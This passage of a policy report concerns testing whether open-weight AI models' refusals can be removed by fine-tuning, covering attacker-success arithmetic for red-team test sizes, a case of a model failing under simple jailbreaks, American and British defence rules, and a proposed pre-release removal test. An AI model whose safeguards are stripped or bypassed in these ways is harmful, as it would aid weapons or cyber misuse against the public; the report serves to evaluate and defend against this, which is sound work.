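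A defence ministry needs to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. A state could spend more than a few million dollars, run a long second round of pretraining and supply documents from its own weapons laboratories. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider such attackers. The study also does not establish the minimum cost of removing the refusals. It shows only that OpenAI's researchers removed them with excellent tools and "mild" adjustment of the training settings, so the assumed budget is a generous upper limit on that cost.

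### How many clean results are enough

Suppose that a model refuses every one of 221 prohibited requests, as many as there were questions in the Army veterans' set. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^221. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/221) ≈ 1.35 percent

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts. A failure rate of 1.35 percent might be tolerable if the only danger were an occasional careless user. An attacker, however, can keep trying. With a 1 percent chance of success per try and 300 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

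1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

The next table shows how well an attacker with 300 tries could do against a model that had passed tests of different sizes with no failures. The figures use the highest failure rate that is still plausible after each test.

| Prompts in the test, all refused | Highest plausible failure rate | Attacker's chance with 300 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | over 99.9% |
| 221 | 1.35% | 98% |
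| 3,000 | 0.10% | 26% |
| 17,500 | 0.017% | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, limiting a persistent attacker's chance of success to 5 percent requires a test with about 58 times as many prompts as the attacker has tries. For 300 tries, that is about 17,500 prompts. This is too many to write by hand, but FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts for its leaderboard, so a government could run a test of this size.

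The arithmetic holds only if the test prompts resemble the attacker's and the tries are independent, and both assumptions can be badly wrong. In one set of tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but failed at least 98 percent of the time under simple attacks. Testing more direct requests would only have made the first result look more reliable. Testers therefore need varied attacks as well as many prompts, and should report the failure rate for each kind of attack.

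Repeated tries at a difficult task are not independent, because a model that fails for lack of skill will tend to fail again. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of professional-level challenges. They thought that many tries might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

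Tests of ability have the same problem in reverse, because failure is the reassuring result. Long simulated attacks are expensive, so testers often run each model only about ten times. A model that fails all ten could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent, and a state that owns the weights can run it hundreds of times without anyone tracking the attempts.

### What American rules require

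President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-security agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing scheme.

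According to Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), the framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Tucker (2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*) reported that many details of the process were still confidential a week later. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit connected with the framework, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

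As written, the order covers only a model's cyber security abilities, not how the model behaves after tuning or how hard its safeguards would be to remove. It also leaves open whether "access" includes permission to fine-tune. Testers who can only send prompts to a model that refuses would learn less about its abilities than a thief who could fine-tune the stolen model to stop refusing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on the developers for money. The government could publish which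 questions it tests, how many attempts it makes and whether it removes the model's refusals before testing, while keeping the tasks themselves secret so that developers cannot train on them and adversaries cannot study them.

Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 covers the AI models that the Department of Defense uses. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, a team from across the department must finish a standard assessment framework by 1 June 2027, and the department must use it to assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing procedures, ethics, security and how long an assessment stays valid. The section does not mention fine-tuning or stolen weights, but the team may add any elements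 it thinks appropriate.

To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, support military operations or other departmental functions, and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems used only for research or testing don't count. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) object in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. If a cyber unit of 40 people trained the refusals out of its model, that model would fall outside the definition, however dangerous it was.

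Basumallik and colleagues also find the timetable slow, given that developers release new leading models many times a year. The department's leaders seem to be in more of a hurry. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

One useful provision lets the department rely on other agencies' assessments, which could spare it from repeating CAISI's work. The department should do this only for models it leaves unaltered. For example, an assessment of gpt-oss-20b would be weak evidence of how EdgeRunner 20B behaves after FitzGerald and colleagues edited it to answer most of the questions it used to refuse.

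The same act gives the intelligence agencies separate duties. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, a law firm's summary, they must set testing standards for publicly available models they host in classified environments, covering safety and lawfulness among other things. They must also evaluate the AI they buy or build, though the act gives little guidance on how. Another section bars the defence secretary from abolishing the red teams, which simulate attacks in support of operational tests, unless Congress first receives a certification. Those teams would be an obvious choice to test whether safeguards can be removed.

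NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, set an earlier deadline than the one for the section 1533 framework. It gave the defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, including ways to check that high-security systems continue to conform. The White House text provides for publication only "where appropriate", so the absence of a public version does not show whether the agencies met the deadline. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Agencies could reasonably read that to include changes to the weights, but they are not required to.

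The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress funds it. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that the memorandum's standards are only as good as the means of verifying them, which include independent evaluation, the test range and enough skilled people.

### Guidance, the next defence bill and Britain's directive

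In January 2025, NIST, CAISI's parent body, published a second draft of its guidance for developers on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST advises developers to anticipate misuse, manage the risk of weight theft, and measure the risk of misuse before deployment. It also acknowledges that a developer can do little to limit misuse once the weights are widely available. The guidance comes closer than section 1533 to addressing what happens when an adversary has the weights, but developers are not required to follow it.

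Congress could use the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 to fill the gap. By mid-October the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The drafts that Basumallik and colleagues examined in July covered autonomous weapons, the reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, AI agents, and competition among suppliers. Incident reporting would help catch changes that might otherwise go unnoticed, provided that a tuned model's loss of refusals counts as an incident. It would be simpler to require directly that every altered version be tested, regardless of how many users it has.

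Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers ethics, safety, security and testing over the whole life of any AI system in British defence. Because the directive is so general, it has to leave project teams to choose most of their own tests. A team that fine-tunes a language model could meet the general demand for reliability with an accuracy test alone, which the Kent team's models would have passed. A test of refusals and caution therefore belongs in the detailed guidance for teams.

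### Testing removal before releasing the weights

None of these American rules requires a developer to try removing its own safeguards before it publishes a model's weights. Wallace and colleagues hope that other developers will adopt their approach, and there is a strong case for it because a developer cannot undo publication.

A good removal test would have two parts. In the first, cheaper part, the developer would try to undo the model's refusals at several fixed budgets, starting at a few dollars. It would repeat each attempt and report the best result, for the reasons that emerged when outsiders repeated the tests of TAR. It would also check that the altered model was still useful and report the results for each subject separately. The second, more expensive part would train the model further in dangerous skills, and would be necessary only if the model came close to a dangerous level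 once its refusals were removed. The developer should set that level before testing and show it to an outside reviewer, which METR suggests as a compromise for companies that do not want to publish fixed thresholds.

Measuring how much it costs to remove a model's refusals is inexpensive and worth doing, even though researchers have removed them from nearly every open-weight model they have tried. The cost will be low for most models, but a developer that knows this can no longer cite its refusal rate as a reason why publication is safe. It has to defend the decision on the basis of what the model can do without its refusals. The test would also identify the occasional safeguard that is expensive to remove.

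Cost is a weak objection for large developers. Even an evaluation budget of several million dollars is at most a few percent of the cost of developing a leading system, and the cheap part of the evaluation costs almost nothing. A small company or university could not afford the expensive part, but it is less likely to have a model that needs it. If it did have one, a government laboratory could do that part of the evaluation.

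Delay is a more serious problem, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones and a few weeks can decide who is ahead. The developer can shorten the wait by offering the model as a hosted service while the tests run. Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3, though for its own reasons, when it released the weights eleven days after the hosted service. That gave the British and American institutes time for a preliminary look, as outsiders, at one field. A developer with its own weights, staff and computers could do more in that time, but probably not a full study like OpenAI's, so it would have to delay models near a dangerous threshold for longer.

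The most troubling objection is that the test creates the kind of dangerous model it is meant to assess. A copy with no refusals and extra training in biology would be worth stealing, and an employee could leak it. If the developer is about to publish the model anyway, a copy that only lacks refusals adds little danger, because anyone could soon make another for a few dollars. The extra biology training adds more, because a novice could not easily repeat that work. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

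A developer should therefore protect such a copy at least as well as its best closed model, let very few people run it, and delete it after the tests. It should also describe the method only in outline, as OpenAI did. Some danger remains, and the extra training isn't worth it for a model with no realistic prospect of reaching a dangerous level. But if a model might reach that level and its developer skips the training, someone else will be the first to test it without restrictions.

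Letting the developer run the test creates a conflict of interest. A company that wants to publish a model has little reason to attack it hard, and a weak attack makes the model look safe. Outside reviewers can reduce this problem if they see the training data and the failed attempts, as METR partly did. Governments can also repeat the test after publication, when they no longer need the developer's permission. That would be too late to stop the release, but it works for foreign models whose developers would never submit to an American or British test. A defence ministry could also use the results to learn what its adversaries had acquired.
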